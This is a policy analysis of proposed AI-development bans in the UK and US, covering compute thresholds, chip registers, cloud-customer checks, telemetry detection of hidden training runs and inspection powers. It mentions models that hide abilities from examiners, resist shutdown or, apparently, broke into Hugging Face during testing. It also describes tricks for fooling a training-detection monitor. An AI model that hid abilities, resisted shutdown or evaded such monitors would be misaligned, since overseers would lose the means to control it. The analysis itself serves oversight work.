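The ControlAI draft requires the home secretary to list compute as a "precursor resource", but it defines compute as a person's capacity to perform operations on AI hardware. By this definition, a company with 10,000 idle chips has a great deal of compute even if it has trained nothing. The definition is suited to tracking who holds chips, but it doesn't limit the size of a training run. The home secretary might be able to add a figure for training compute through a separate power to set thresholds that count as evidence of a material improvement in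 a precursor skill. Ministers could then change the figure without a new Act, but Parliament would vote for the ban without knowing how much AI work it would stop.

The US threshold would cover many existing models. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the industry, had identified more than 30 models above 10^25 FLOP by June 2025. Developers have released many more since then, but they rarely publish their training compute, so any count relies on estimates. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts between 103 and 306 such models by the end of 2028 if current trends continue.

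A lower limit would also cover scientific work. ESM3, a protein-design model that EvolutionaryScale announced in 2024, took about 1.07 × 10^24 FLOP to train, just above the MIRI draft's limit and far below the US one. Casar told reporters he was excited about AI's potential for "medical breakthroughs", according to Roll Call, and a threshold of 10^25 FLOP would allow models like ESM3.

A biological model can be dangerous even at a small scale. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which Trump revoked in 2025, required developers to report general models trained with more than 10^26 operations but set the threshold at 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences. A ban could also set separate limits, although developers would then argue about which category a mixed model belonged to.

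### How better methods erode the limit

Developers keep making training more efficient, for example by improving a model's design or choosing its data more carefully, so a fixed limit permits more capable models each year. Scher and colleagues accept that models trained at the limit they propose would be more capable, "potentially much more", by the time an agreement took effect.

Suppose 10^25 FLOP is just enough today to produce some dangerous ability. If training methods become three times as efficient each year, the same ability will need 10^25 ÷ 3^3 FLOP after three years, or about 3.7 × 10^23. If they become six times as efficient each year, it will need 10^25 ÷ 6^3, or about 4.6 × 10^22. At the chip speed assumed above, a 100-day run would take about 107 H100s in the first case and about 13 in the second, which would fit in two ordinary AI servers holding eight each.

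Estimates of the real rate of algorithmic progress differ widely. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) found that the compute needed to match a leading image-recognition model of 2012 had fallen 44-fold by 2019, halving about every 16 months. For language models, *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) estimated a halving time of about eight months, with a range from five to 14. That is a nearly threefold gain in efficiency each year, with a range from about 1.8-fold to 5.3-fold. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, guessed about fourfold a year in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (2025).

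| Improvement each year | Basis | FLOP needed after three years | H100s for a 100-day run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7-fold | Hernandez and Brown | 2.1 × 10^24 | 610 |
| 2.8-fold | Ho and colleagues, central estimate | 4.4 × 10^23 | 130 |
| 4-fold | Amodei's guess | 1.6 × 10^23 | 45 |
| 6-fold | Just above Ho and colleagues' range | 4.6 × 10^22 | 13 |

All these figures assume that a new method helps a small training run as much as a large one. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) challenged this assumption in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. The earlier research on language models implied that methods had become about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues tested the main innovations on small models and found less than a tenfold gain. From other published work, they estimated that the remaining innovations contributed less than another tenfold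 gain, for a total of less than a hundredfold.

They then compared two designs at several scales: the LSTM, which was common before 2017, and the transformer, which has largely replaced it in language models. The transformer's advantage grew as they added compute. By extending that trend to large models, they could account for a gain of about 6,930-fold, most of which came from the change of design.

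If this is right, someone with a dozen chips has gained much less from research than a large laboratory has, and the figure of 13 H100s may be far too low. But the experiments measured how well models predict text, which doesn't include everything that later training can add to a small model. The sixfold case is therefore more useful for planning than as a forecast. A ban might also slow the improvement by stopping large experiments and restricting research on methods, though AI systems that do research could speed it up.

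### What a training limit misses

Much of a model's ability now comes from reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and a program adjusts the weights to make successful attempts more likely. DeepSeek reported in January 2025 that reinforcement learning raised a version of its V3 model from 15.6 to 71 percent on the AIME, a difficult mathematics competition for American school students. The company later reported that the reinforcement learning took about 101,000 chip-hours, compared with almost 2.8 million for training V3.

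If the chips worked at the same rate in both stages, the reinforcement learning took about 1.2 × 10^23 FLOP, slightly above the MIRI draft's separate limit for later training. But chips usually perform fewer operations per hour in reinforcement learning, so the real figure may have been below the limit. So if the developer had started from a legal model, even this strict limit might have allowed a very large improvement in mathematical ability.

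The law also has to specify which operations count. Writing a token takes about two operations per parameter, while training on it takes about six. If a model writes 20 solutions of equal length and the developer trains it on only one, a limit that counted only training would miss about 87 percent of the operations.

California's law on frontier developers solves part of this problem by adding the compute for fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material changes to the compute for the original run. This creates paperwork, especially for people who start from someone else's model. A small company that fine-tunes a freely available model can't work out the total if the original developer never published how much compute it used.

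The US bill is blunter, because its pause would forbid any modification of a covered system. Nobody would need to count the compute used in later training, but the rule could also stop a developer from retraining a model to remove a dangerous ability. The new department is supposed to supervise such repairs, but it wouldn't be fully staffed until the pause ended. Unless the bill contains an exception, a company that discovered that its model resisted shutdown could withdraw the model but not repair it. But the pause wouldn't cover later improvements to a model trained with slightly less than 10^25 FLOP, unless the compute used for them counted toward the total.

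#### Heavy computation during use

A developer can also get better results from a finished model by letting it work longer on each problem. In December 2024 the ARC Prize Foundation reported that an early version of OpenAI's o3 model scored 75.7 percent on the foundation's ARC-AGI-1 reasoning test. The score rose to 87.5 percent, with no additional training, when the model used about 172 times as much computation.

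*Trading Off Compute in Training and Inference* (Villalobos and Atkinson, 2023) estimated that developers could often cut training compute about tenfold, without losing performance, by using ten to 100 times as much compute each time the model runs. On that estimate, a model trained at the MIRI draft's limit of 10^24 FLOP could match one trained with 10^25, as long as its owner could afford to run it. This would matter more for a laboratory trying to solve a few important problems than for a chatbot with millions of customers.

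A cap on total computation during use would be a poor remedy. A model with 100 billion parameters performs 10^25 operations to write 50 trillion tokens, and Google said in May 2025 that its products and services were processing 480 trillion tokens a month. The cap would therefore shut down popular services long before it stopped a small group running one dangerous project. A cap on each task would target dangerous projects more precisely, but officials would have to monitor customers' activity, and a customer could divide one project into many small requests. An advantage of the British definition of compute as capacity is that the same chips count whether their owner uses them to train a model or to run one.

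#### Copying ability from a larger model

In distillation, a developer trains a small model on the answers of a larger one. DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples, most of them generated with R1, to train a 32-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen model, which then scored 72.6 percent on the AIME. When DeepSeek used large-scale reinforcement learning instead of distillation on a Qwen model of the same size, that model scored 47 percent.

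The extra training took very little compute. Even if each example had been 10,000 tokens long, one pass through the examples would have taken about 1.5 × 10^21 FLOP, well below the level at which the MIRI draft requires approval. A ban on large training runs would stop developers from training new, more capable teacher models, but they could still copy abilities from existing ones.

Legislators have tried to close this gap by also taking the teacher model into account. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 covered a model distilled from a frontier model if the distillation cost more than $5 million. That would have excluded distillation as cheap as DeepSeek's. The EU AI Act's preamble instead counts the computation used to generate training data toward a model's total. This is more thorough, but it requires developers to know where their data came from,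 and a company that collects text from the web can't tell how much of it was generated by a larger model.

### Keeping the limit current

If methods improve threefold a year, starting with a limit ten times lower delays a given ability by about two years and one month. If they improve sixfold, the delay is only 15 months. However, the lower limit also immediately prohibits many models that are probably harmless, such as ESM3, and drafters would have to write exceptions for them.

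Alternatively, the limit could fall each year as methods improve. Legislators could write the reduction into the law or leave it to an official. Under the US bill, the secretary of artificial intelligence would adjust the 10^25 figure annually. Under S. 2938, the energy secretary could propose a new definition of an advanced system, but Congress would have to approve it, as Congress Docket notes. Congress's approval would make a change more legitimate, but waiting a few months for it could let a dangerous model through. An official could act sooner, but might also raise the limit under pressure from the industry. Drafters could prevent this by requiring Congress to approve increases but not reductions.

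An automatic reduction would avoid yearly disputes, but its rate could be wrong. Suppose the law divided the limit by three every year. If methods improved sixfold a year, the limit would be eight times too high after three years. If they improved only 1.7-fold, it would be almost six times lower than necessary, and some companies and universities would lose their work for no benefit.

Even if the limit is reduced at the right rate, it eventually becomes very hard to enforce. A limit that starts at 10^25 FLOP and falls threefold each year reaches 10^22 in a little over six years. Someone with a single H100 could then exceed it in about 290 days. Officials can find a data center with thousands of chips, but they would need much more intrusive powers to check everyone who owns a single chip. A falling limit therefore works best as a temporary measure while researchers try to make advanced AI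 safe. If legislators want it to last for decades, they will also have to slow the improvement in training methods.

Capability triggers avoid the need to guess this rate. The law could apply extra restrictions when a model passes a test for a dangerous ability, whatever its training compute. This would catch distilled models and those improved by reinforcement learning, and examiners could account for heavy computation during use by giving the model plenty of compute during the test. But the test comes only after the developer has created at least part of the ability, and it may miss abilities that the model hides or that appear only with tools the examiners didn't try. Small developers also might not be able to afford thorough testing. A compute threshold could exempt most of them, though it would have to be low enough to include dangerous models trained with little compute.

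The ControlAI draft aims to intervene earlier by requiring the home secretary to prescribe precautions for developers, including filtering training data and making sure that reinforcement learning doesn't reward precursor skills. Developers would also have to manage harmless abilities likely to improve a precursor skill. For example, a model that gets better at finding bugs in software will probably get better at breaking into computers too. The burden on each developer must be proportionate to the risk, which should protect most small companies. But a strict reading of the draft could make it hard to improve any good programming assistant.

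Before making these rules, the home secretary would have to give Parliament an assessment of the threats and of how each precaution would reduce them. The assessment would also have to explain why the precautions provide "a reasonable degree of assurance" and don't restrict more than the threats require. The home secretary would have to review the assessment at least every six months. In six months, methods would improve about 1.7-fold at the slower of the two rates used above and about 2.4-fold at the faster.

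That schedule is quick enough to be useful, but if the experts making the assessment couldn't honestly call any set of precautions adequate, the home secretary could not lawfully issue the rules. The main ban would still apply, but developers would have no official list of precautions to follow.

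## Tracking chips, data centers and cloud customers

To enforce any limit on compute, officials have to know who controls enough chips to exceed it. They must find the chips, track them as owners sell and move them, and learn who rents them and what for. They can measure a cluster (a group of connected chips) in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100s that would have the same computing speed.

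### Finding the chips

Sales records are the best starting point. Nvidia designs most AI chips, and Taiwan's TSMC makes about 90 percent of the most advanced processors used in them. Scher and colleagues propose collecting several years of records from chip makers, distributors and server makers such as Dell and Supermicro, and comparing them with what owners declare. A company that bought 2,000 chips and declared 1,200 would have to account for the other 800.

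A few companies own much of the hardware. Nvidia told investors in 2025 that about half of its data center revenue came from large cloud companies. The largest owners' share of chips in use is probably higher, because that figure measures only Nvidia's sales and leaves out the chips Google designs for itself. Officials could account for most of the country's AI computing by dealing with a few companies.

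Large data centers are also easy to see. Satellites can pick out a site with more than 10,000 H100s by its size, its electrical substation and the heat it gives off. The chips alone would draw more than 7 megawatts, and the local utility would know which customer was using it. Some factories use as much electricity, so an inspector would have to visit a suspicious site to see what was inside. A group of 16 H100s draws only about 11 kilowatts, roughly as much as a fast home charger for an electric car, so nobody could find them from an electricity bill.

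Scher and colleagues would therefore use different methods for clusters of different sizes.

| H100-equivalents | Time to reach 10^25 FLOP | Planned registration | Some of the most useful domestic methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 28 hours | Day 1 | Compulsory reporting, sales records, satellite images |
| 10,000 | 12 days | Day 1 | Compulsory reporting, sales records, satellite images |
| 1,000 | 4 months | Day 10 | Compulsory reporting, sales records, interviews with technicians |
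| 100 | 3 years | Day 100 | Compulsory reporting, payments to owners, sting operations |
| 16 | 20 years | Year 2 | Compulsory reporting, payments to owners, sting operations |

The drafters base these times on 8-bit arithmetic at half of peak speed, about 2.5 times the rate used earlier. They think a cluster of 10,000 is probably easy to find, are unsure about 1,000, and expect the search to become quite difficult below 100. Their timetable allows more time than their own treaty, which gives governments 120 days to list every cluster above 16. The slower timetable is more believable because police can't arrange sting operations against hundreds of small owners in four months.

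The drafters chose 16 H100-equivalents partly because a cluster of that size would need about two years to reach their limit of 10^24 FLOP. To enforce the US bill's higher threshold, a register could cover clusters of about 320 H100-equivalents or more, since a cluster of that size could reach 10^25 FLOP in a year. But if the threshold fell to a third of its level each year to keep up with better methods, the register would have to cover clusters as small as 12 after three years. Legislators who expect to lower the threshold should require small clusters to be registered from the beginning, because sales are easier to trace while the records are recent.

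### Keeping the register accurate

Under the MIRI draft, each entry in the register would give a cluster's location, the type and number of its chips, their serial numbers where available, and how they are connected. Because a register goes out of date as soon as someone sells a server, governments would update it at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before anyone moved a chip. A national law could put these duties on the owners. Broken chips would stay on the register until an official certified their destruction, so an owner couldn't report working chips as scrap and keep them.

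New chips should enter the register before they reach a buyer. Scher and colleagues propose tracking them from the factories that make the memory and processors to the plants that assemble the servers. The US government could order Nvidia, an American company, to report every sale. Britain has no chip company of that size, so it would have to rely on importers, customs declarations and whatever information Nvidia agreed to share.

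Serial numbers don't prove much by themselves, because an owner can copy a number into a report without having the chip. Recent Nvidia data center chips also contain a secret key. An inspector can send the chip a random number and check that it returns a signature only that key could have produced.

The same exchange can help locate the chip. A server at a known location sends the random number and times the reply. Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so if the reply arrives within five milliseconds, the chip can't be much more than 500 kilometers away. An owner can delay the reply to make a chip seem farther away, but can't make it seem closer. The method is imprecise, since Paris and Amsterdam are both within 500 kilometers of a server in London. To confirm that a chip is in a particular building, a regulator would need a timing server very close to that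 building.

Some of these tools exist and others are still research.

| Feature | Status in 2026 | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Serial numbers and sales records | In use | Owners can lie about where a chip is |
| Secret key that identifies the chip | Built into recent Nvidia data center chips | Doesn't reveal what the chip is doing |
| Readings of power, memory use and activity | Built into Nvidia chips since 2016 | Whoever controls the computer can fake them |
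| Location software | Nvidia announced an optional version in December 2025 | Owners can decline to install it |
| Signed readings that the owner can't alter | Research | Needs new chips or changes to old ones |
| Remote shutdown | Research | A hacker might use it too |

In November 2025, Scher and colleagues estimated that chips secure enough for this purpose were two to five years away. They thought engineers could modify existing chips in another one or two years, as long as officials already knew where the chips were. They treated tracking software only as a supplement because owners could refuse to update their chips. A national law could require the update, but it would work only on registered owners.

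Nvidia opposes the last feature in the table, the remote off switch. It said in 2025 that its chips had no such switch and shouldn't have one, because attackers could exploit a hidden control. This is a serious objection to a switch that could disable a hospital's computers, but a weaker one to signed readings, which would let a regulator see how busy a chip was without being able to interfere with it.

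### What the UK bill would ask of cloud providers

Many developers rent their chips from cloud providers, which therefore hold useful records. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist et al., 2024) compares these providers to banks, which governments already require to identify customers, keep records and block illicit payments. It argues that cloud providers could do similar work for AI regulators, including cutting off customers who break the rules.

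Section 12 of the ControlAI draft would apply much of this idea in Britain. The home secretary could designate any company that produces, supplies, distributes, controls or makes available AI computing in the UK, and would have to give priority to those with a significant national share. Adding a company to the published list would take only a notice with reasons, but removing one would need Parliament's approval.

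A designated company would have to keep a register of its customers, recording who they are, how much computing they receive and what they want it for. The home secretary could ask to see the register at any time. The company would also file regular returns on its total capacity, the share going to each large customer, and any material change since the last return. Regulations would set how often the company filed and how large a customer's share had to be for the customer to be listed.

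The rule about purpose is weak because a provider would have to record a customer's purpose only "so far as is known to the provider", and the draft doesn't require the provider to ask. The draft makes it a crime to give false information under section 12 to conceal something, but it isn't clear that this covers a customer who lies to a provider. Parliament could require large customers to declare their purpose, and could make a false declaration an offense.

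The returns would also use the wrong measure, a customer's share of the provider's capacity. If the regulations set the level at 1 percent, a provider with 500,000 H100s could leave out a customer using 4,900 of them, who could reach 10^25 FLOP in about two months, but a provider with 2,000 would have to list a customer using 21. It would work better to set the level as a fixed number of chips.

A third problem is that the register covers people to whom a company makes computing available, which may exclude the company itself. Google trains its models in its own data centers, so its customer register might omit the largest AI project there. Heim and colleagues would not let a company avoid the rules by describing its work as internal. The UK bill could do the same by requiring a provider to list its own AI teams as customers.

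Every provider, designated or not, would have to tell the home secretary if it knew or suspected that a customer was using its computing to commit an offense under the bill, and the home secretary would publish guidance on the warning signs. Under a similar duty in Britain's money-laundering rules, firms filed about 870,000 suspicion reports in the year to March 2024, many of them to protect themselves. Far fewer customers rent thousands of AI chips, so there would be fewer reports, but vague guidance could still leave officials with too many about ordinary fine-tuning. Money-laundering law also forbids firms to warn customers they have reported. The draft has no such rule, so a developer could be warned and delete the evidence or move the weights before officials arrived.

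### American proposals for customer checks

American proposals have mostly concerned foreign customers. In January 2024, the Commerce Department proposed that US cloud providers verify the identity of foreign customers and report those who trained large models that could help with cyberattacks. Heim and colleagues wanted the government to extend the checks to American customers who used enough computing power to train a frontier model.

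The department had not issued a final rule by January 2025, when Trump revoked the Biden order that called for the reports on training. The identity checks also rested on an order Trump had signed in January 2021, so the authority for them remained. Neither order would have required a provider to check an American laboratory's identity.

In December 2024, Sen. Mitt Romney, a Utah Republican, and four colleagues introduced a bill that would have put similar checks into law. The U.S. Senate's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024), or S. 5616, would have required cloud providers and sellers of advanced chips to collect a foreign customer's name, internet address and beneficial owner, meaning the person who ultimately controls the company. These companies would also have had to record where the customer planned to use the product and report customers or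 deals that might threaten national security. A company that failed to comply could have been fined up to $1 million a day. The bill lapsed two weeks later, when that Congress ended.

S. 5616 would need large changes to help enforce a domestic ban. It counted anyone in the United States as a US person, so a foreign engineer could have avoided the checks by renting chips while visiting the country. Its register of data centers also started far too high, at 10^20 operations a second, or about 100,000 H100s at 16-bit precision and 50,000 at 8-bit. An owner of 10,000 H100s would not have had to report them, although that many chips could reach the US ban's threshold in about a month. Owners above the line would have reported only their name and the site's location, so a regulator would not have known how many chips to expect there.

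The UK draft bill's coverage of chip sellers is still worth copying. The Commerce proposal covered only rented computing, so a customer could have avoided it by buying the chips. The UK bill covers both rentals and sales because it applies to anyone who supplies or distributes the hardware.

### Telling a training run from other work

A cloud provider knows from its billing records how many chips a customer rented and for how long, so it can calculate the most computing the customer could have done. A 100-day run at the US bill's threshold takes about 2,900 H100s, so the provider can rule out almost all its customers without looking at their work. Heim and colleagues note that customers can fake a name or an address but would find it nearly impossible to alter these records.

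The provider also needs to know whether a large customer is training a model or running one. It already measures power use and the traffic between machines to keep its equipment working. In a typical training run, thousands of chips work in step and repeatedly exchange updates to the weights. When a company serves an existing model to the public, activity rises and falls with demand, and the chips need to exchange much less data. Heim and colleagues concluded that providers could probably recognize large training runs from these measurements. Providers could not tell which model a customer was training, or on what data, without seeing the customer's code or files.

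Cloud customers can disguise their work. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) listed classifying that work reliably while protecting privacy as an unsolved problem. It warned that customers might add misleading activity or split a job among several accounts.

*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) tests how well such disguises work. Rahman and Tajdari ran 1,404 jobs, including training, inference, scientific computing and cryptocurrency mining, on nine models of Nvidia chip. Once a second, they recorded nine readings that the chips already produce, such as power, temperature and memory use, none of which exposes a customer's data or weights. Rahman works at MIRI, whose draft agreement depends on this kind of monitoring, so independent researchers should repeat the tests.

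They then trained a program to label each job as training or something else. It was right 98.2 percent of the time, missing 1.1 percent of training and wrongly flagging 3.06 percent of other work as training.

The researchers alternated between improving the program and inventing disguises to fool it. They slowed the chips down, made training imitate cryptocurrency mining, and mixed training with up to 20 times as much inference. New disguises often worked at first. After the researchers trained the program on other disguises, it correctly classified, on average, about 95 percent of the work disguised by a method it had not seen.

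The program did much worse when the evader had a copy of it. In one trick, the evader trained only while the copy put the chance of training below 30 percent, and switched to other work when the estimate rose. Tricks like this initially escaped detection up to 94 percent of the time. Even after the program received more training, it caught only 43 to 87 percent of unfamiliar tricks of this kind. A regulator would therefore have to guard its detection program and replace it if someone stole it.

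Regulators have a lasting physical advantage in detecting training, because training a model on a piece of text takes about three times as much computation as having the model read it. An evader can hide the extra energy use by mixing in other work, but a large training run would then need many more chips or much more time.

#### Why a small error rate can still be too high

An error rate of 3 percent can produce mostly false alarms on a cloud service, because most jobs there are innocent. Suppose a provider has 10,000 jobs running and ten of them are secret training runs. At the rates Rahman and Tajdari found, the program would probably catch all ten but would also flag about 306 innocent jobs, so only about one alarm in 32 would be real. In the study, 97 percent of the alarms were correct, but more than 60 percent of the jobs were training.

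The solution is to check first which customers have enough chips to break the law. If only 50 do, the program would wrongly flag one or two of them, and officials could ask those customers for an explanation. This check is necessary anyway, because most training is legal and the program doesn't measure how large a run is.

#### What the tests leave out

None of the study's training jobs used reinforcement learning, in which a laboratory can have the model generate answers on one group of chips and train it on another. The program would correctly label the first group's work as inference, and an inspector might not realize that this work was part of a training run.

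The program detected at least 99.6 percent of disguised training on several chips at once, and Rahman and Tajdari argue that training across many chips is harder to hide because of the traffic between them. That is plausible, but they haven't shown it at the scale of a frontier training run, which uses thousands of chips. The largest machines in the study had eight chips.

The method's most important limitation is that it depends on genuine readings. A customer who rents chips normally can't alter the readings, but a company that owns its data center can, because it controls all the software on the machines. Rahman and Tajdari say regulators would need chips with tamper-resistant readings, a signed channel to send them through, and protection against anyone replacing the detection program. Without these, the method works least well on companies that train models in their own data centers,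 including some of the most advanced developers.

### Moving chips into monitored sites

The MIRI draft deals with untrustworthy readings by putting inspectors where the chips are. Every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents would have to be in a declared site, where inspectors could use cameras and measure power and network traffic themselves. They could also rerun part of a declared job to see whether it produced the same result. If they couldn't establish what the chips were doing, the owner would have to switch them off.

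Large data centers could stay where they are if their owners installed the necessary equipment. Smaller owners might have to move their chips into a larger building and use them over the internet, as cloud customers already do. They would still own the chips, though the government could offer to buy them or subsidize their electricity. If the government took the chips by force, the Fifth Amendment would require it to pay the owners.

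Inspectors could also make some sites unsuitable for training. With the methods of 2025, chips need much faster connections to train a large model than to run one. If inspectors limited the speed of the cables between groups of chips, a company could keep serving its customers but would struggle to train a new model. This limit is easier to check than software because an inspector can look at the cables. It would fail if researchers found a way to train over slow connections, which is one reason the draft would also restrict research.

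For a country acting alone, moving every cluster above 16 chips seems excessive as a first step. Two standard AI servers contain 16 chips, so a university department that bought a third server would have to send its machines elsewhere. With no rival to convince, a government could start by monitoring sites with more than 1,000 H100s and require smaller owners only to register. Enforcement would be slower, because if someone broke the law, officials would have to find and shut down many scattered sites instead of a few known ones.

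### Stopping new data centers

A government could also limit the supply of computing power instead of monitoring how people use it. Sanders's March bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026, S. 4214), would halt both construction and upgrades of data centers. Congress could lift the moratorium only by passing laws that required federal approval of AI products, prevented job losses, shared the industry's wealth, and protected the environment and household electricity bills. One of those laws would also have to state expressly that it ends the moratorium.

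The bill covers any site used to develop or operate AI models "at scale", a term it doesn't define. It also covers sites above 20 megawatts that have liquid cooling or can supply at least 20 kilowatts to a single rack of servers. If cooling and other equipment double the power each chip needs, 20 megawatts is enough for about 14,000 H100s. The power and cooling criteria could also cover a weather-forecasting supercomputer that nobody uses for AI.

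A building site is much easier to monitor than a training run. Officials wouldn't need access to anyone's software, and neighbors would notice the construction. The moratorium would also keep the list of large sites short, which would help a regulator just starting its register.

But S. 4214 wouldn't restrict what companies do with the data centers they already have. Those 14,000 H100s could reach 10^25 FLOP in about three weeks, and the largest existing sites could do it in a few days. The moratorium would limit the size of future training runs without stopping dangerous ones now. Its effect would also depend on whether "upgrading" includes replacing worn-out chips. If it does, the country's computing power would gradually shrink, since AI chips usually last only a few years. If it doesn't, owners could install faster chips as the old ones failed.

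The energy secretary would publish quarterly reports on each AI data center, including its energy use, water use, noise and wages. The secretary could use subpoenas and inspections to check the information. The reports wouldn't have to include the number of chips or their purpose. With those two additions, they could form the basis of a national register.

Companies could respond to a national ban by building abroad. To prevent this, S. 4214 would ban exports of computing hardware for AI data centers to any country without comparable laws. Few countries, if any, have all the laws the bill lists, so the export ban would affect allies as well as rivals. American chip makers would lose much of their foreign business, and other countries would have a strong reason to develop their own chips.

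The MIRI draft proposes a milder limit on supply. It would let its governing council cap annual chip production at a level high enough to replace old chips and modestly expand approved uses. A single country could impose such a cap only on chips made or sold within its borders.

### Cost, privacy and trade secrets

The paperwork would cost large customers little. Heim and colleagues propose rules for workloads that cost tens of millions of dollars or more, and providers already collect most of the required information. Taking basic readings from chips doesn't noticeably slow the work, but more detailed monitoring can slow it greatly. Rahman and Tajdari cite a system that takes many more measurements and makes a job run at least 13 times as long. The largest costs would come from modifying chips, moving small clusters and leaving machines idle while inspectors decided whether they were safe.

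Customers might object that officials could learn who they are and what they are working on. American courts have generally accepted this kind of record-keeping. In *California Bankers Association v. Shultz* (1974), the Supreme Court upheld a law that made banks keep customer records and report certain transactions. But in *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), it struck down an ordinance that let police inspect hotel guest registers on demand, because a hotel owner who refused could be punished before a neutral official had reviewed the request. An American version of section 12 should therefore let a provider challenge a request before facing a penalty.

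AI companies would worry more about their trade secrets. A jump in a laboratory's computing use could reveal that it was preparing a new model, and the stated purpose of the computing could reveal what kind. Some cloud providers, including Google and Microsoft, also develop AI, so a customer might have to describe its plans to a competitor. The provider already sees the customer's computing use, but it doesn't need to see the purpose, which the customer could send directly to the regulator.

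Under the UK draft, officials could use the information only to carry out their duties under the law or to investigate and prosecute offenses under it, so they couldn't pass a customer list to the tax authorities. But those duties include an annual report on international risks, and the home secretary could share the report and its secret annex with foreign governments. The sharing would have to be necessary and proportionate, but it might still give another country details of a British company's computing. In the United States, a company in that position might be able to claim compensation. The Supreme Court held in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto Co.* (1984) that trade secrets can be property, and that the government may have to pay if it discloses secrets it promised to protect.

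Privacy would suffer most if the register had to include individual chips. It would then cover students, small businesses and people working at home, and officials might have to search houses to verify it. Scher and colleagues doubt that governments could monitor consumer computers and think it would be wrong to try.

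## Supervising developers and stopping a project

Officials can use a register of chips to learn who could train a large model, but not what the model can do. For that, they need the developer's plans, access to the model, and employees willing to talk. They also need the power to halt the work at once if they find something alarming.

### The American department

Under the US bill, the new Department of Artificial Intelligence would supervise developers mainly through the plans they file and the approvals they need. According to *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* (Tom's Guide), the department could inspect powerful models before release. It could also order a developer to disconnect a dangerous system from the internet, modify it or disable it.

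A plan helps only if it commits the developer to details an inspector can check, such as the training compute, the sources of data and the dates of tests. Developers regularly save copies of the weights during training, so they can test a model before training ends. Anthropic's 2024 safety policy called for a new assessment whenever compute, adjusted for better methods, had grown fourfold. A rule like this leaves a long gap at the end of a run. Even if a developer tests each time compute doubles, the last test before the end of a 100-day run at constant speed is on day 50. Testing every ten days would be safer.

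Approval before release may also come too late. Roll Call describes the approval as coming before public deployment, but a model can do harm while only its developer is using it. MeriTalk reported that the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face in July were still being tested. The law should therefore also require approval before a developer's own staff start using a new model.

Disconnecting a model is quick and can easily be reversed, but it doesn't affect copies running elsewhere. An order to modify a model assumes that the developer can remove an ability, which is doubtful. *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Łucki, Wei and colleagues, 2024) examines a method meant to erase dangerous knowledge and shows that training the model on just ten unrelated examples recovered most of it. The department should do its own tests to try to recover a removed ability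 before it lets a model back into use. Making a model inoperative is more reliable, provided the developer deletes every copy.

A president who opposed the ban could easily weaken a cabinet department by appointing a secretary who ignored violations or dismissing one who pursued them. Prosecutors might not help enforce the ban either. In November 2026 the Justice Department announced a task force to coordinate its work on AI, which the department now calls "super intelligence". According to the National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force*, the task force can ask prosecutors to notify it before they seek charges in AI cases. It is meant partly to protect American leadership in the technology, which could make it reluctant to approve a case against a leading company.

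Some critics worry more about a department that is too powerful. Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, warn against creating a regulator that is likely to be misused, for example by concentrating power in a few companies. A licensing system could have this effect because large companies can afford the paperwork more easily than small ones. If a slowdown becomes necessary, Fist, Khan and colleagues would set danger thresholds for automating AI research and give companies that cross one an incentive to move resources to safer work.

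For now, federal supervision is voluntary. A June 2026 executive order created a process for developers to share models with the government before release, according to ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. In September, six companies signed a one-page accord that provides for internal evaluations, outside audits and board reviews, as the Brazilian magazine Veja reported in *O que é a força-tarefa criada por Trump para política federal*.

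Congress could also give officials some of these powers without a ban. Veja describes a bill by Reps. Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran that would require developers to keep the ability to shut their systems down, and would let the homeland security secretary order a halt to dangerous ones. S. 2938, the U.S. Senate bill for a testing program, provides for classified tests and would require developers to supply details of a system's training and design. According to Congress.wiki's copy of the bill, they could not deploy the system commercially until they complied.

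### The British powers, from mildest to most severe

ControlAI's draft of the UK bill gives the home secretary a series of increasingly forceful powers.

| Power | When the home secretary could use it | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Required precautions in training | At any time, through regulations | None, but a review at least every six months |
| Challenge inspection | The company has certain duties under the law, or officials reasonably suspect illegal development | None |
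| Preservation notice | Data or equipment may be relevant to an investigation or to other work under the law | Set in the notice, with no maximum |
| Suspension notice | A company has broken the law or is likely to, and its work risks contributing to superintelligence | Set in the notice, with no maximum |
| Emergency direction | A precursor skill is at or near a level that poses a material risk to national security | Six months, renewable |

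Developers would have to take precautions, such as filtering training data, in their everyday work. If prosecutors showed that a developer had ignored a precaution connected to the risk of superintelligence, that would be enough to prove recklessness unless there was evidence to the contrary.

The court would also have to consider whether the developer had failed to act on warnings or test results. This could discourage testing, because a developer can't be faulted for failing to act on results it doesn't have. The draft should expressly require ministers to include tests for precursor skills among the required precautions, which it doesn't do now.

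#### Inspections with secret tests

A challenge inspection is a visit to check whether a company is obeying the law, and the draft doesn't require advance notice. An inspector could enter business premises at a reasonable time without a warrant, copy records and demand explanations. The company would also have to give the inspector working access to its AI systems for testing. The inspector could forbid the company to watch or record the tests, or keep any details of them, so that it couldn't train its next model to pass them.

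It would be hard for inspectors to keep their questions secret from a developer while the model runs on the developer's own machines, since those machines process every question. Inspectors would have to either trust the developer to turn off its logs or run the model on a computer that they, the inspectors, controlled.

The wording might also keep inspectors out of some laboratories. Unless they suspect illegal development, they can visit only companies that have duties as computing providers or "monitoring obligations" under the section on precautions. That section doesn't mention monitoring, so a developer that rents its chips could argue that it has no such obligations. Inspectors can also act if they suspect that someone is developing superintelligence or doing prohibited research, but not if they suspect that someone is running a finished system. If officials thought someone was running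 a stolen superintelligence, they might have to rely on ordinary police powers.

#### Orders to preserve and to stop

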